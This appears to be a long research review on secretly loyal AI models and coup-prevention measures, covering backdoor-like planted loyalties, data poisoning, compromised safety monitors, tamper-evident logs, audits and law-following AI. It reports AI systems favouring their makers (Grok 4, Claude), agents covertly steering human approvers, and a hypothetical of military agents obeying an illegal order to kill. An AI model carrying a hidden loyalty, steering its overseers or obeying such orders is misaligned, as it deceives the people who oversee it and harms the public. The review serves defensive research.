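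The principal is the person, company or state that benefits from such a planted, undisclosed loyalty. It could be a chief executive, as Davidson and colleagues fear, but it could also be a foreign intelligence service that only wants security holes in a rival's software. The topic is therefore somewhat wider than human power grabs.

### Two dimensions

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action-space breadth is how freely the model can choose what to do for the principal. Both are matters of degree, and the table illustrates the extremes with a cooking assistant that has an undisclosed loyalty to Alder Tea, an invented company.

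| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow conditions** | If a user asks for a scone recipe, the assistant adds a set sentence recommending Alder Tea. | If a user asks for a scone recipe, it works out how best to promote Alder Tea to that user. |
| **Broad conditions** | It looks for a good moment in every conversation, but only ever adds the same sentence. | In every conversation, it judges whether Alder Tea could benefit and how, perhaps by leaving a rival off a list. |

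The top left case is close to an ordinary backdoor. A tester who happened to ask about scones would see the sentence and could then search for it elsewhere. The bottom right case has no fixed sentence to search for, and any single answer could pass for an honest opinion about tea, so the tester would have to compare many answers about Alder Tea with answers about its competitors.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, similarly distinguish backdoors from what they call sophisticated secret loyalties. They think the difference depends mainly on the model's capability, because the same tampering that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a more capable one to plan on its principal's behalf. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to do this but might soon acquire them. If they are right, experiments on current models could understate the danger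 from future ones.

### Five research questions

To learn what a secretly loyal model would look like, Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build test models across the whole range of the two dimensions and share them under rules on what to disclose. Only narrow examples exist so far, and nobody knows whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help its principal.

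Researchers have spent about a decade on detecting and removing backdoors, but have hardly tested these methods on secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who could only converse with test models deliberately trained to have a secret loyalty detected little. Monitoring the training data worked better.

One promising test uses matched controls. An auditor could show a model the same set of business plans many times, changing only the name of the person who would profit. Let $s(A)$ be the model's average rating when person $A$ profits, and let $B_1, \dots, B_k$ be comparable people. Then

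$$d(A) = s(A) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s(B_j)$$

measures how much better the model treats $A$ than the others. A large value is a reason to investigate, but it could also come from flattering news coverage in the training data. A small value is only mildly reassuring, since the loyalty might concern something other than business plans, or the model might recognise the test and behave well.

The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests testing for loyalty to about 25 high-priority principals, mostly company leaders and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 if one includes everyone with access to training at the leading companies. An automated test could handle that many names, but if it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent ones, it would produce about one false alarm among 25 names and about 100 among 2,000.

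Interpretability researchers could look for the same asymmetry inside the model by testing whether one person has special weight in its decisions. They would need to distinguish loyalty from the large amount of ordinary information a model stores about any famous politician, which would be difficult.

Defenders also need to know which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, so they can protect the right parts of the training process. This isn't obvious, because later training might erase the loyalty, or the model might learn something broader than intended, such as sympathy for authoritarian governments in general rather than for one dictator. The essay considers this second obstacle but finds little evidence that it will hinder attackers.

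Good monitoring could confine a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, but a plotter might compromise the monitor too. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few altered training examples compromised a safety filter but changed its ordinary performance so little that routine testing could miss the problem. They think defenders may need monitors from a different supplier.

The last question is whether investigators can find and remove a loyalty in a finished model without knowing what activates it. Removing the loyalty would not undo what the model had already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that learns, nine months after releasing a coding agent, that a foreign state had compromised the agent. By then the agent has written most new software in the United States, and nobody can tell which of that software is safe.

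Researchers have begun to take up this agenda. Two of them lead a research stream on secret loyalties, according to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, and the tracks of Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* in July 2026 follow some of the same directions. All of this would count as dedicated work under the strict rule, but it still amounts to only a few papers, a training programme and a weekend hackathon.

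### The case of Grok 4

The agenda's real-world example may not have been deliberate. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. Kwon and colleagues use the case to show what undisclosed favouritism towards one person can look like in a widely used product, whether or not anyone intended it.

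If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty, because nobody intentionally gave it one. A model that knows who made it might infer that its maker's opinions are relevant when it is asked for its own. Training can also produce a real loyalty by accident. The essay on schemer motivations gives the example of a badly designed reward that makes a model loyal to the chief executive. Consulting someone's views is weaker evidence of loyalty than acting in their interests.

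However, that explanation comes from the company itself, and Grok's answers can't confirm it, because a planted preference and an accidental one could lead to the same searches. Complete, trustworthy records of the training process would be much better evidence, because they would contain any added instructions or data that favoured Musk.

Zershaaneh Qureshi describes similar behaviour in research by Owain Evans. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. The comparison resembles the test with matched controls, and it revealed a bias that there was no sign anyone had planted. Auditors who look for secret loyalties should therefore expect to find accidental favouritism too, which a company would also want to correct even though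 nobody planted it.

### Objections

Kwon and colleagues argue that lawyers and regulators can't deal with secret loyalties alone, because people can't protest against a loyalty they don't know about. Somebody first needs a technical way to find it. They accept that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, such as a published instruction to favour the company's owner. Their argument is persuasive about detection, but governance is still needed, because finding a loyalty achieves little if the principal can suppress the finding.

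*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* treats backdoor research as the natural place to start, but argues that secretly loyal AI has different properties. It should be fairly easy to test whether backdoor research already covers secret loyalties. If existing methods worked in all four corner cells of the table, there would be less need for a separate field.

A related objection is that alignment researchers will solve the problem anyway. Kwon and colleagues reply that a secret loyalty, unlike an accidental goal, has a specific beneficiary to look for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* goes further and calls secret loyalties "strictly easier" to defend against than misalignment. One reason it gives is that defenders with enough computing power could imitate the attack and study the traces it leaves. Another is that catching a culprit can stop that person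 from trying again, while an accidental fault may return in the next training run.

"Strictly" is probably too strong, since an attacker can adapt to the defenders' tests. Catching the culprit also helps less if that person runs the company. The essay's argument is strongest when the attacker is a rogue employee and the company's leaders want to find the secret loyalty.

Readers of the agenda have warned that research on test models with secret loyalties will teach people how to make them. One of the agenda's contributors, speaking personally, agreed that the work was dual-use but thought researchers could reduce the risk by publishing what they learn from a test model without describing how they made it. The contributor could see no better way to have mature defences ready before real attacks arrive. But without a description of the method, other researchers can't easily check whether a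 test model resembles a realistic threat. Sharing the models with vetted groups would partly solve this.

Others have questioned whether a language model, which lacks a person's continuous life, can be loyal at all. The definition mostly doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what the model does and who caused that behaviour. A model that consistently steers contracts towards one person is a problem whether or not it has anything like devotion.

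### Who might tamper with a model

Secret loyalties are hard enough to detect in a finished model that much of the practical effort may have to go into protecting the training process. Banerjee and Aarne think the integrity of AI systems, meaning their freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, receives much less attention than protection against theft.

| Attacker | Main way in | Banerjee and Aarne's assessment |
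|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Hacking, recruiting employees, compromising suppliers | The most likely to attack |
| Insiders | Their own legitimate access | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents | Access they receive in order to do AI research | Probably not yet capable, but may be soon |
| Terrorist groups | Adding harmful material to public data | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed |

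Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might expose them. Banerjee and Aarne also point to junior researchers, who work directly with the training data and model and attract less notice.

*AI Integrity* is hard to count because its main purpose is American national security and only part of one section discusses executives. Under the strict rule, the paper as a whole would probably get no credit, although its proposals are more directly relevant to secret loyalties than almost anything in the conference tracker.

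The threat will probably also grow as AI does more of AI research. Tampering with training data could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, according to *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Davidson, 2026).

### Recording where training data came from

The first step in preventing secret loyalties is to keep a provenance record, which lists the origin of every piece of training data. Developers would record the web address and collection date of text from the internet. They would also record which AI system wrote any AI-generated text, because a model can pick up another model's traits from data that looks innocuous. Developers would log every edit and filter, and ask outside suppliers to document who had handled the data.

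If a model turns out to favour a politician, investigators can use a record of where its training data came from and how it was changed to look for unusual sources or unexplained changes. But the record can't show that the data is harmless, since an accurately labelled document may still be poisoned, meaning that somebody wrote or altered it to change the model's behaviour.

Developers therefore need filters as well, and these would have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that if poisoned text made up about three parts in a million of the original data, a filter that caught 99.9% of it could still let through enough to plant a backdoor in a very large model. The exact figure is doubtful, because they extrapolate from experiments on much smaller models and because a backdoor is simpler than a flexible loyalty. They also know of no technique for detecting some of the best-disguised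 data. By regularly testing the filter on samples it should catch, a developer can at least check that nobody has disabled it.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A training log records what people and software did to the model, and when. To be useful against an insider, it has to reveal later alterations. A common way to achieve this is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. If $r_t$ is the log's entry at step $t$ and $H$ is the function that calculates hashes, each new hash can incorporate the previous one:

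$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t)$$

Changing an old entry then changes every hash after it, so anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would notice the mismatch. Someone outside the company needs to hold a copy, because an executive who controlled the only one could rewrite an entry and recalculate every hash after it.

This shows that nobody has altered the log since the outsider received the hash, but not that the entries were true when written or that the log includes everything important.

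A complete record would also be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like developers to save the model at every step of training, together with the data and settings for that step. If a model had 5 trillion parameters at two bytes each, one copy would take up 10 terabytes, and copies from 100,000 steps would take up a million terabytes, before adding anything else. Developers could save the model less often, but this would leave gaps for investigators to fill.

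In principle, an auditor could fill the gaps by repeating part of the training and checking for the same result. This doesn't work well at present, because even without tampering, two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on making training repeatable.

AI companies should keep a separate log of the instructions their staff give to AI systems. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that someone plotting to create a secretly loyal AI would probably need an AI research system to do the technical work, and would have to tell it fairly plainly what to do. Those instructions, written by a human, would be easier to monitor than the work of a superhuman system. The argument assumes that the plotter can't use an unlogged copy of the system, which may be false for the head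 of the company.

### Restricting who can make changes

Access controls limit who can alter the data, the code or the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to a dataset and any release of a new model. The record of each release should show who approved it, which tests they ran and how they intend the model to behave.

These controls are preventive, so they provide little evidence about an existing model. They force a plotter to recruit or deceive more people, but approvers may not understand what they are approving, and the controls fail if executives are exempt.

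Banerjee and Aarne also propose dividing knowledge of the data filters among separate teams, so that one disloyal engineer can't learn how to get past all of them. They acknowledge that this slows work down and concentrates power among the few researchers who know the whole system. Many other security measures also reduce productivity, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to invest enough in them.

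### Checking the model in use

The work Longview Philanthropy wants to fund includes checking a model's hash, a digital fingerprint of its weights, against an independent registry. The developer would test the final model, calculate its hash and send that to the registry. The computers that run the model would then regularly recalculate the hash and compare it with the registered one. Banerjee and Aarne would prefer the hardware itself to do this, so that an operator couldn't simply report the expected hash.

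Comparing the hash of a model's weights with the hash its developer registered can reveal whether someone has secretly replaced a tested model with another. A match doesn't show that the registered model was loyal to begin with. The check also misses changes to the written instructions that operators give a model when it runs, since these are separate from the weights. It doesn't work during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

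The registry has to be independent because, if the company ran it, an executive could register a disloyal replacement as the official version. An outsider has to hold the log's latest hash for the same reason.

### Audits by outsiders

Outside auditors can check whether the company followed its own procedures and whether the model behaves suspiciously, if they have enough access. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Most outside auditors can also only ask questions.

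Access is improving in places. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google cannot see the outside evaluator's test questions. That makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the organisation AVERI in January 2026. It has defined four levels of assurance for audits and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to information companies don't publish.

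An Illinois law that the governor signed in July 2026 also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. These audits check whether a company meets its obligations, so they don't have to include a search for hidden loyalties. They could still make tampering harder if those obligations came to include logs and access controls.

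Even a thorough search can miss a secret loyalty, so finding none doesn't prove that the model has none. That result is more informative when auditors can also examine the history in the logs and use the registered hash to confirm that the model they examined is the one people use.

### The risk of state control

Longview warns applicants that such mechanisms could become tools for state control over how companies train models. The risk depends on what officials can see and what they can refuse. A government registry that stored only hashes would reveal almost nothing about the models. If officials could refuse to register a model, they would have a veto over which AI systems people may use. If they could also see the training data, they could press a company to remove criticism of the government from it, or to make the model loyal to them. The model would still pass every integrity check,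 because the company would have authorised the change.

Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless give the US government a large role because they think foreign states are the most likely attackers. They want intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security and share information about threats. The agencies would then also learn where each company's security is weakest, which could help someone in the government who wanted to seize power. Banerjee and Aarne also want the government to test the models it buys for ideological bias, but warn that these tests easily become politicised because people disagree about what is neutral.

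Spreading the checks among several bodies would reduce this risk. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from more than one company and get their evaluation tools from someone other than the developer. Models from different companies could then check one another's work, and a secret loyalty in one might show up as a disagreement with the others. This would fail if the same principal had compromised every company, or if one company were so far ahead that no comparable model existed. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends these cross-checks, though it considers it more likely than not that one company will get that far ahead.

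## Research on whom AI systems should obey

Integrity checks don't help if the developer approved a model that carries out any order its owner gives. Some researchers have therefore asked whose orders an AI system should follow, and which orders it should refuse no matter who gives them, even the head of the company that built it or the head of state.

### Rules against helping with a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to put such refusals into their model specifications and government contracts. Their most general rule is that AI systems should follow the law and not help others break it. A system with this rule would refuse to hack a parliament's computers whether the request came from a stranger, its developer's chief executive or the president.

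Some steps towards a coup may be legal. In one scenario, an AI company replaces its engineers with an AI system. Its managers reject ethical limits that would slow work down, so the system follows any lawful instruction, including one to plant a secret loyalty, which no law forbids. Davidson and colleagues therefore want a separate rule requiring AI systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass a developer's security.

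Other rules would depend on where the system works. In government, it would serve the institution's official purpose, not the personal or partisan interests of the people running it. In a company, it wouldn't help executives undermine board oversight. More speculatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human uprising. This last rule would be easier to test than a general duty to obey the law, but it has gaps too, since armed robots could surround a parliament and keep its members out without firing.

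A law containing such rules would be hard to pass or repeal, while a company could quickly adopt or drop an internal policy. Contracts fall in between, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own but can threaten to buy from someone else.

To make the rules work in practice, Davidson and colleagues would extend companies' existing refusal training and monitoring to coups, but they expect several kinds of failure. The specification may not cover a situation, or the training may be poor, so they want several independent groups to look for both problems by trying to make the model help with a coup. It may also turn out that no current method can make a model withstand determined manipulation, in which case they recommend deploying the model more cautiously.

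### Models trained without refusals

A rule in a specification has no effect on a model that nobody trained to follow it, such as the "helpful-only" models without guardrails that AI companies sometimes keep for research. Evaluators need these models to test whether AI could help design a weapon, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Alignment auditors also need test models that misbehave.

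This makes it hard to write a rule for AI systems that do AI research. A flat ban on helping to train models without guardrails, or with secret loyalties, would stop a plotter, but it would also stop researchers who study secret loyalties, whose requests might be identical to the plotter's. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the system could either help by default, with a later review of the logs to catch misuse, or refuse until several people had approved the request. They would require more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power, since those are more likely to produce a dangerous model.

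Even if helpful-only models are restricted or deleted, the fine-tuning that technical staff often do for research can produce a new one. If everyone else obeyed the ban, a person who evaded it would have exclusive access to the new model's capabilities. Davidson and colleagues say that defending against this needs more research.

### Law-following AI

Work on the proposal that AI systems should obey the law began with blog posts and now includes a long law review article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It focuses on AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, says the agent should obey the law whether or not that person wants it to.

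O'Keefe and his coauthors worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is also loyal but treats the law only as a possible source of trouble for its employer. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the speed limit. The henchman refuses to commit a crime only if its employer would probably get caught. The table compares four kinds of agent, and its last row adds the separate rule from Davidson and colleagues.

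| Agent | Asked to hack the legislature, with a high risk of getting caught | Asked to hack the legislature, with almost no risk | Asked to plant a secret loyalty where no law forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply obedient | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| AI henchman | Advises against it | Complies | Complies |
| Law-following | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| Law-following, with a ban on secret loyalties | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

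*Law-Following AI* illustrates the danger with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers. Law-following agents would refuse the order, but with agents that obey illegal orders, she may never need to ask a person who could refuse or tell a journalist.

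The argument is strongest for government. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that scholars disagreed about whether lawsuits could keep private companies' AI agents within the law, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. Human officials often have legal immunity, but they can still fear prison, disgrace or a hostile committee hearing, and many have a conscience. An AI agent that is only loyal has none of these reasons to hold back.

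The law may also leave an AI system's victims with nobody to sue. In an example from the 2025 article, an American prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner loses some of his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue the system, because it isn't a legal person. The state may be immune, and the medical staff were also deceived. The article proposes barring AI agents from such jobs unless someone has shown that they reliably follow the law.

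To follow the law, an agent has to find the relevant rules, work out what they require, apply them to the facts and decide whether the risk of acting illegally is too high. O'Keefe and his coauthors care most about the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic duties not to injure people. They wouldn't require an agent to obey every rule, and they would let it take some legal risks.

Many crimes require intent, and people disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. The article suggests inferring intent from the agent's instructions or its written reasoning. Preventing crimes may not require settling that question. Fraud, for example, requires a false statement, so an agent that never makes false statements to get someone's property can't commit it.

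Developers could instead train agents to follow a set of moral values. O'Keefe and his coauthors prefer the law because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about it, whereas a company's values come from a small, unrepresentative group of employees.

### An order that a court would probably strike down

Longview's reservation about law-following AI agents concerned orders that look valid but that a court might later strike down, not clearly illegal ones such as an order to kill a senator. Suppose an AI agent maintains a country's electoral register. Three weeks before an election, the interior minister orders it to suspend 40,000 registrations, mostly in districts where the opposition is strong. He cites a statute that allows suspension when there is reasonable evidence of fraud, and his ministry's lawyers have approved the order. The evidence is a list of people who share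 a name and birth year with a voter registered elsewhere.

An obedient agent would confirm that the order came from the minister and carry it out. A law-following agent would first check the minister's authority, which seems sound because the statute lets him suspend registrations. It would then look at how courts have applied the statute, and might find two rulings that require evidence about each voter and a chance for that voter to reply. A shared name is weak evidence about any one person, and nobody has contacted these voters.

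The agent now has to decide what the law requires in this case. It could rely on its own reading, but *Law-Following AI* warns that this might lead to radically unorthodox conclusions. The article describes a more appealing approach, in which the agent predicts what a court would decide, so that a human institution keeps final authority. The prediction has to exclude some facts, such as the possibility of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. By the same reasoning, the agent should ignore that no court is likely to hear this case before election day, because the delay affects whether the minister will face consequences but has no bearing on whether the order is lawful.

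The approval from the ministry's lawyers is harder to deal with. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the attorney general. O'Keefe and his coauthors leave open whether Congress could require agents that would refuse to follow such an interpretation. If the agent must accept every official legal opinion, the minister only needs a compliant lawyer. If it ignores them all, software overrules people whose job is to interpret the law. A sensible compromise is to treat the opinion as evidence of what a court would say, and to give it little weight here because it doesn't mention the two rulings. Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that a court would strike the order down.

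How much legal risk should it accept? The article gives no formula, but a simple one shows what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that the order is unlawful, $H$ the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, and $C$ the cost of refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm if $pH > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If wrongly suspending 40,000 voters is ten times as bad as leaving some duplicate entries on the register, the agent should refuse when the probability that the order is illegal exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At 80%, it should refuse. For an order to shut off a possibly contaminated water supply, wrongly refusing might be nine times as bad as wrongly complying. The threshold would then be 90%, and an 80% probability that the order is illegal wouldn't justify refusing.

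An agent that estimated $H$ and $C$ for itself could justify almost anything. Legislators or regulators should probably set thresholds in advance for broad classes of orders, with low thresholds for those involving elections or the use of force, although whoever sets them will have a good deal of power.

The agent could refuse and still write to the voters, look for real duplicates and tell the minister what evidence would make a suspension lawful. It could also consult a human lawyer, as the article suggests for hard cases. The minister could ask his human staff to suspend the registrations instead, and they would have to decide whether to take responsibility for doing so. If a court then upheld the order, the agent should comply, because it would no longer have to predict the ruling.

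### Objections

Breaking the law is sometimes good. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, points out that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law. Davidson had previously thought that a sensible version of law-following would leave enough room for change, since people can amend laws, but he concedes to Filan that it might lock in too much. His example is California declaring independence illegally, with its own AI systems and much of the country on its side. Once a government has automated its army, the army's training will already determine whom it would support, even if nobody chose this deliberately.

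Davidson suggests telling AI systems to act wisely in a constitutional crisis and consider everyone's interests, instead of always following the letter of the law. This might well produce better decisions than a struggle between generals. But a company would probably train the system's idea of wisdom, and the case for using the law was that a company's values shouldn't settle such questions.

The law can also help the person seizing power. In an autocracy, agents that rigorously obey the law could enforce censorship and report dissidents, a problem that *Law-Following AI* lists as unsolved. In a democracy, a leader could first pack the courts and legislature, then give only legal orders. Davidson says that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. Law-following AI therefore protects better against a sudden coup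 than against the slow removal of checks and balances. A rule against serving partisan interests would help with the slow removal, but it is much vaguer than a rule to follow the law.

Emergency powers raise a similar difficulty. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. His next orders may be lawful if his account is true, so he could fool even an agent that knew the law perfectly. The agent could ask for evidence or wait for the legislature to confirm the emergency, but if a foreign power really had attacked, people could die during the delay. It may be better to decide before any emergency which orders need approval from several officials.

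Courts could also become too powerful. If every AI agent in the country follows the courts' interpretation of the law, one district judge could change the behaviour of all of them overnight. O'Keefe and his coauthors suggest sending disputes over interpretation to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. Davidson and colleagues worry about the highest court. If its judges announced that they were taking over the government, the army would probably ignore them, but AI systems that always deferred to the court would obey. In the interview, Davidson proposes that AI systems predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Filan replies that good faith is hard to define. Davidson thinks AI systems can work with such loose ideas much as people do, which is plausible for most cases, but in a coup people would disagree about who was acting in good faith.

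Existing laws may also be a poor fit for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are legal because they are harmless when a person does them, but become harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Other laws would become too strict if they were enforced perfectly. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Legislators often write rules assuming that officials will enforce them selectively.

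Finally, governments may not want to buy AI that can refuse their orders. Davidson says that little now stops the American executive from demanding versions without guardrails, and that a handful of companies might struggle to resist. Competition with other countries adds pressure to deploy quickly. O'Keefe and his coauthors reply that requiring AI to follow the law would sacrifice less than banning it from government, and would let legislators debate which laws it must follow. They suggest Congress could void official actions by untested agents. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also calls for testing agents before they receive any government power.

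Davidson hopes that trustworthiness will be a selling point, because governments will want proof that their AI has no hidden loyalty to the company that made it. He is probably right, but a president who wants that proof doesn't necessarily want a system that can refuse his orders. Sales to autocratic governments abroad are a harder problem. A company could sell them only models with guardrails, but the guardrails might miss many of the narrow tasks involved in running a surveillance state, since each looks harmless on its own. Davidson also expects this restriction only to delay autocracies, since China would eventually sell its own systems to those that want them.

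### What companies have written down

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's specification for its Claude models, goes beyond a duty to obey the law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage that tells Claude to refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

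Because the test is legitimacy, the clause could cover a step towards a coup, such as planting a secret loyalty, even where no law forbids it. But Claude then has to judge what is illegitimate, and no court rules authoritatively on that.

Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate training data, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The clause can only protect people from models that Anthropic trains to follow it. It would not make a helpful-only research model, or a special edition for a government, refuse if that model's training left the clause out.

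The company could also remove the clause. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't say who may change it or who has to approve a change. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, since the text is at best a second draft. That is reasonable for most of the document, but less so for this clause, because an executive whose request Claude had refused could delete it and train a more cooperative successor. Requiring outside approval for changes to the passages on power would prevent this and leave the rest of the document easy to amend.

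The version of OpenAI's Model Spec quoted in *Law-Following AI* requires models to "comply with applicable laws" and prohibits them from taking illegal actions or producing illegal content. This rule is close to law-following AI and has the same weakness. On its own, it would not stop a model from taking a legal step towards a coup. O'Keefe and his coauthors wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how well either company's systems actually followed the law.

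### Tests and reporting channels still to develop

Much of this work is legal scholarship, which falls outside the technical AI safety portfolio. The technical part is training models to follow such rules and testing whether they do. Even this part is hard to count, because law-following AI is also meant to prevent fraud and extortion. Under the strict rule, an experiment on refusing a president's illegal orders would count, but one on refusing to help scammers would not, even if both used the same method.

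Models are getting better at legal reasoning. On LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2%. According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-5 scores almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. These results suggest that a model could recognise many illegal orders, but they don't show that it would refuse them, and the same legal knowledge could help it carry them out.

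Testers could distinguish a law-following model from a henchman by giving a model the same illegal order many times and changing only the chance that anyone will find out. A law-following model should refuse equally often, while a henchman should refuse less often as that chance falls. The test should also include lawful orders that look suspicious, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the illegal ones. Davidson and colleagues warn that overly cautious rules reduce productivity and give a would-be usurper a respectable excuse to remove them.

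Specifications also need testing. When a rule is ambiguous, a model could follow what the rule's author meant, but the author could then rely on intentions that aren't evident in the text. If the model instead judges which reading is reasonable, somebody may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't choose between these approaches, but recommend devoting an extremely large amount of effort and computing power to finding unusual cases, including absurd ones, and checking how the specification applies to them and how the model responds.

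Long tasks may be the hardest to test, since a plotter can split a coup into pieces that each look innocent. One request might ask for a list of which officers live near the capital, and another for a draft emergency decree. Suppose a plan takes 50 requests and a model has a 2% chance of recognising the danger in each, independently of the others. The chance that it notices at least once is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

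A single refusal may achieve nothing if the plotter can give the same request to another copy of the model. Copies also tend to miss the same things, so the chance that at least one refuses is probably lower than if their mistakes were independent. Researchers would need to test whole projects, with many agents and memory of earlier requests, as well as single conversations.

An AI system's refusal to help with a coup is more useful if someone learns of the request. Davidson and colleagues propose "AI whistleblowing", in which the system alerts independent people when it receives such a request. False alarms could make this unworkable. If a government's AI systems handled 10 million requests a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, the recipients would get 100 false reports every day. They would soon stop reading the reports carefully, and a plotter could deliberately trigger more false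 ones.

The reports would also have to go to several bodies at once, such as a court, members of different parties in the legislature and an outside auditor, because reports sent only to the head of state's office would be useless against the head of state. An authoritarian government could use the reports to learn which citizens had asked an AI system how to organise a protest. Limiting them to requests from officials and company insiders would reduce that danger, provided the government couldn't quietly widen the limit.

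## Research on overseeing the people who control AI

An AI system that refuses or reports suspicious orders is one protection against someone plotting to seize power. Another is to let other people see, and sometimes block, what the leaders of a company or government do with AI that does exactly what they order. Banks, armies and public auditors have long used such controls against dishonest insiders. Much of the research therefore adapts these controls to a workforce of AI agents.

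### Approval by several people

The simplest control is to require several people to approve any consequential action, such as starting a large training run or removing a safeguard. Whoever wants the work done submits a request stating what the AI agents will do, for whom, and with how much computing power. The approvers read it, and software releases the computing power once enough of them have signed. Cryptographers can split a digital key among five people so that any three of them, but no fewer, can use it together. The rule then needn't depend on one administrator's honesty, though someone who can rewrite the software that checks the key can still bypass the rule.

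A lot depends on who picks the approvers. Suppose each senior manager has a 20% chance of going along with an improper request from the chief executive. If the rules name three approvers in advance, the chance that all three agree is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If he can ask any three of ten managers, he needs only three willing people among the ten, and the chance is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.2^{j}\, 0.8^{10-j} \approx 32\%$$

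The calculation assumes that the managers decide independently. People who all fear the same boss don't, so 0.8% is too low.

Approvers may also sign without thinking. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe a trial in which AI agents covertly favoured one option and the people they were advising chose it 86% of the time. They suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the queue and measuring how many the approvers reject. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to list the decisions that only humans may authorise. As of November 2026, it was unclear which decisions the leading companies would commit to leaving to humans.

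Using AI systems as approvers would be faster, but it may not divide power. Separation of duty is a security principle that requires several distinct participants for a sensitive task. *AuthorityLens* (2026) applies it to 13 configurations of three AI coding tools. An added agent may just gain the same power to act alone that another agent already had. If either of two agents can delete a file alone, adding the second has made the file less safe. And if the chief executive controls the model behind every AI approver, their approvals add no check beyond his own.

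### Records of use and computing power

Usage records help when someone uses a model without asking for approval. Each record contains the user's identity, the model, the instructions, the output and the computing power used. Davidson and colleagues propose showing the records for high-stakes uses to trusted outsiders, including legislators from all major parties, and publishing redacted versions.

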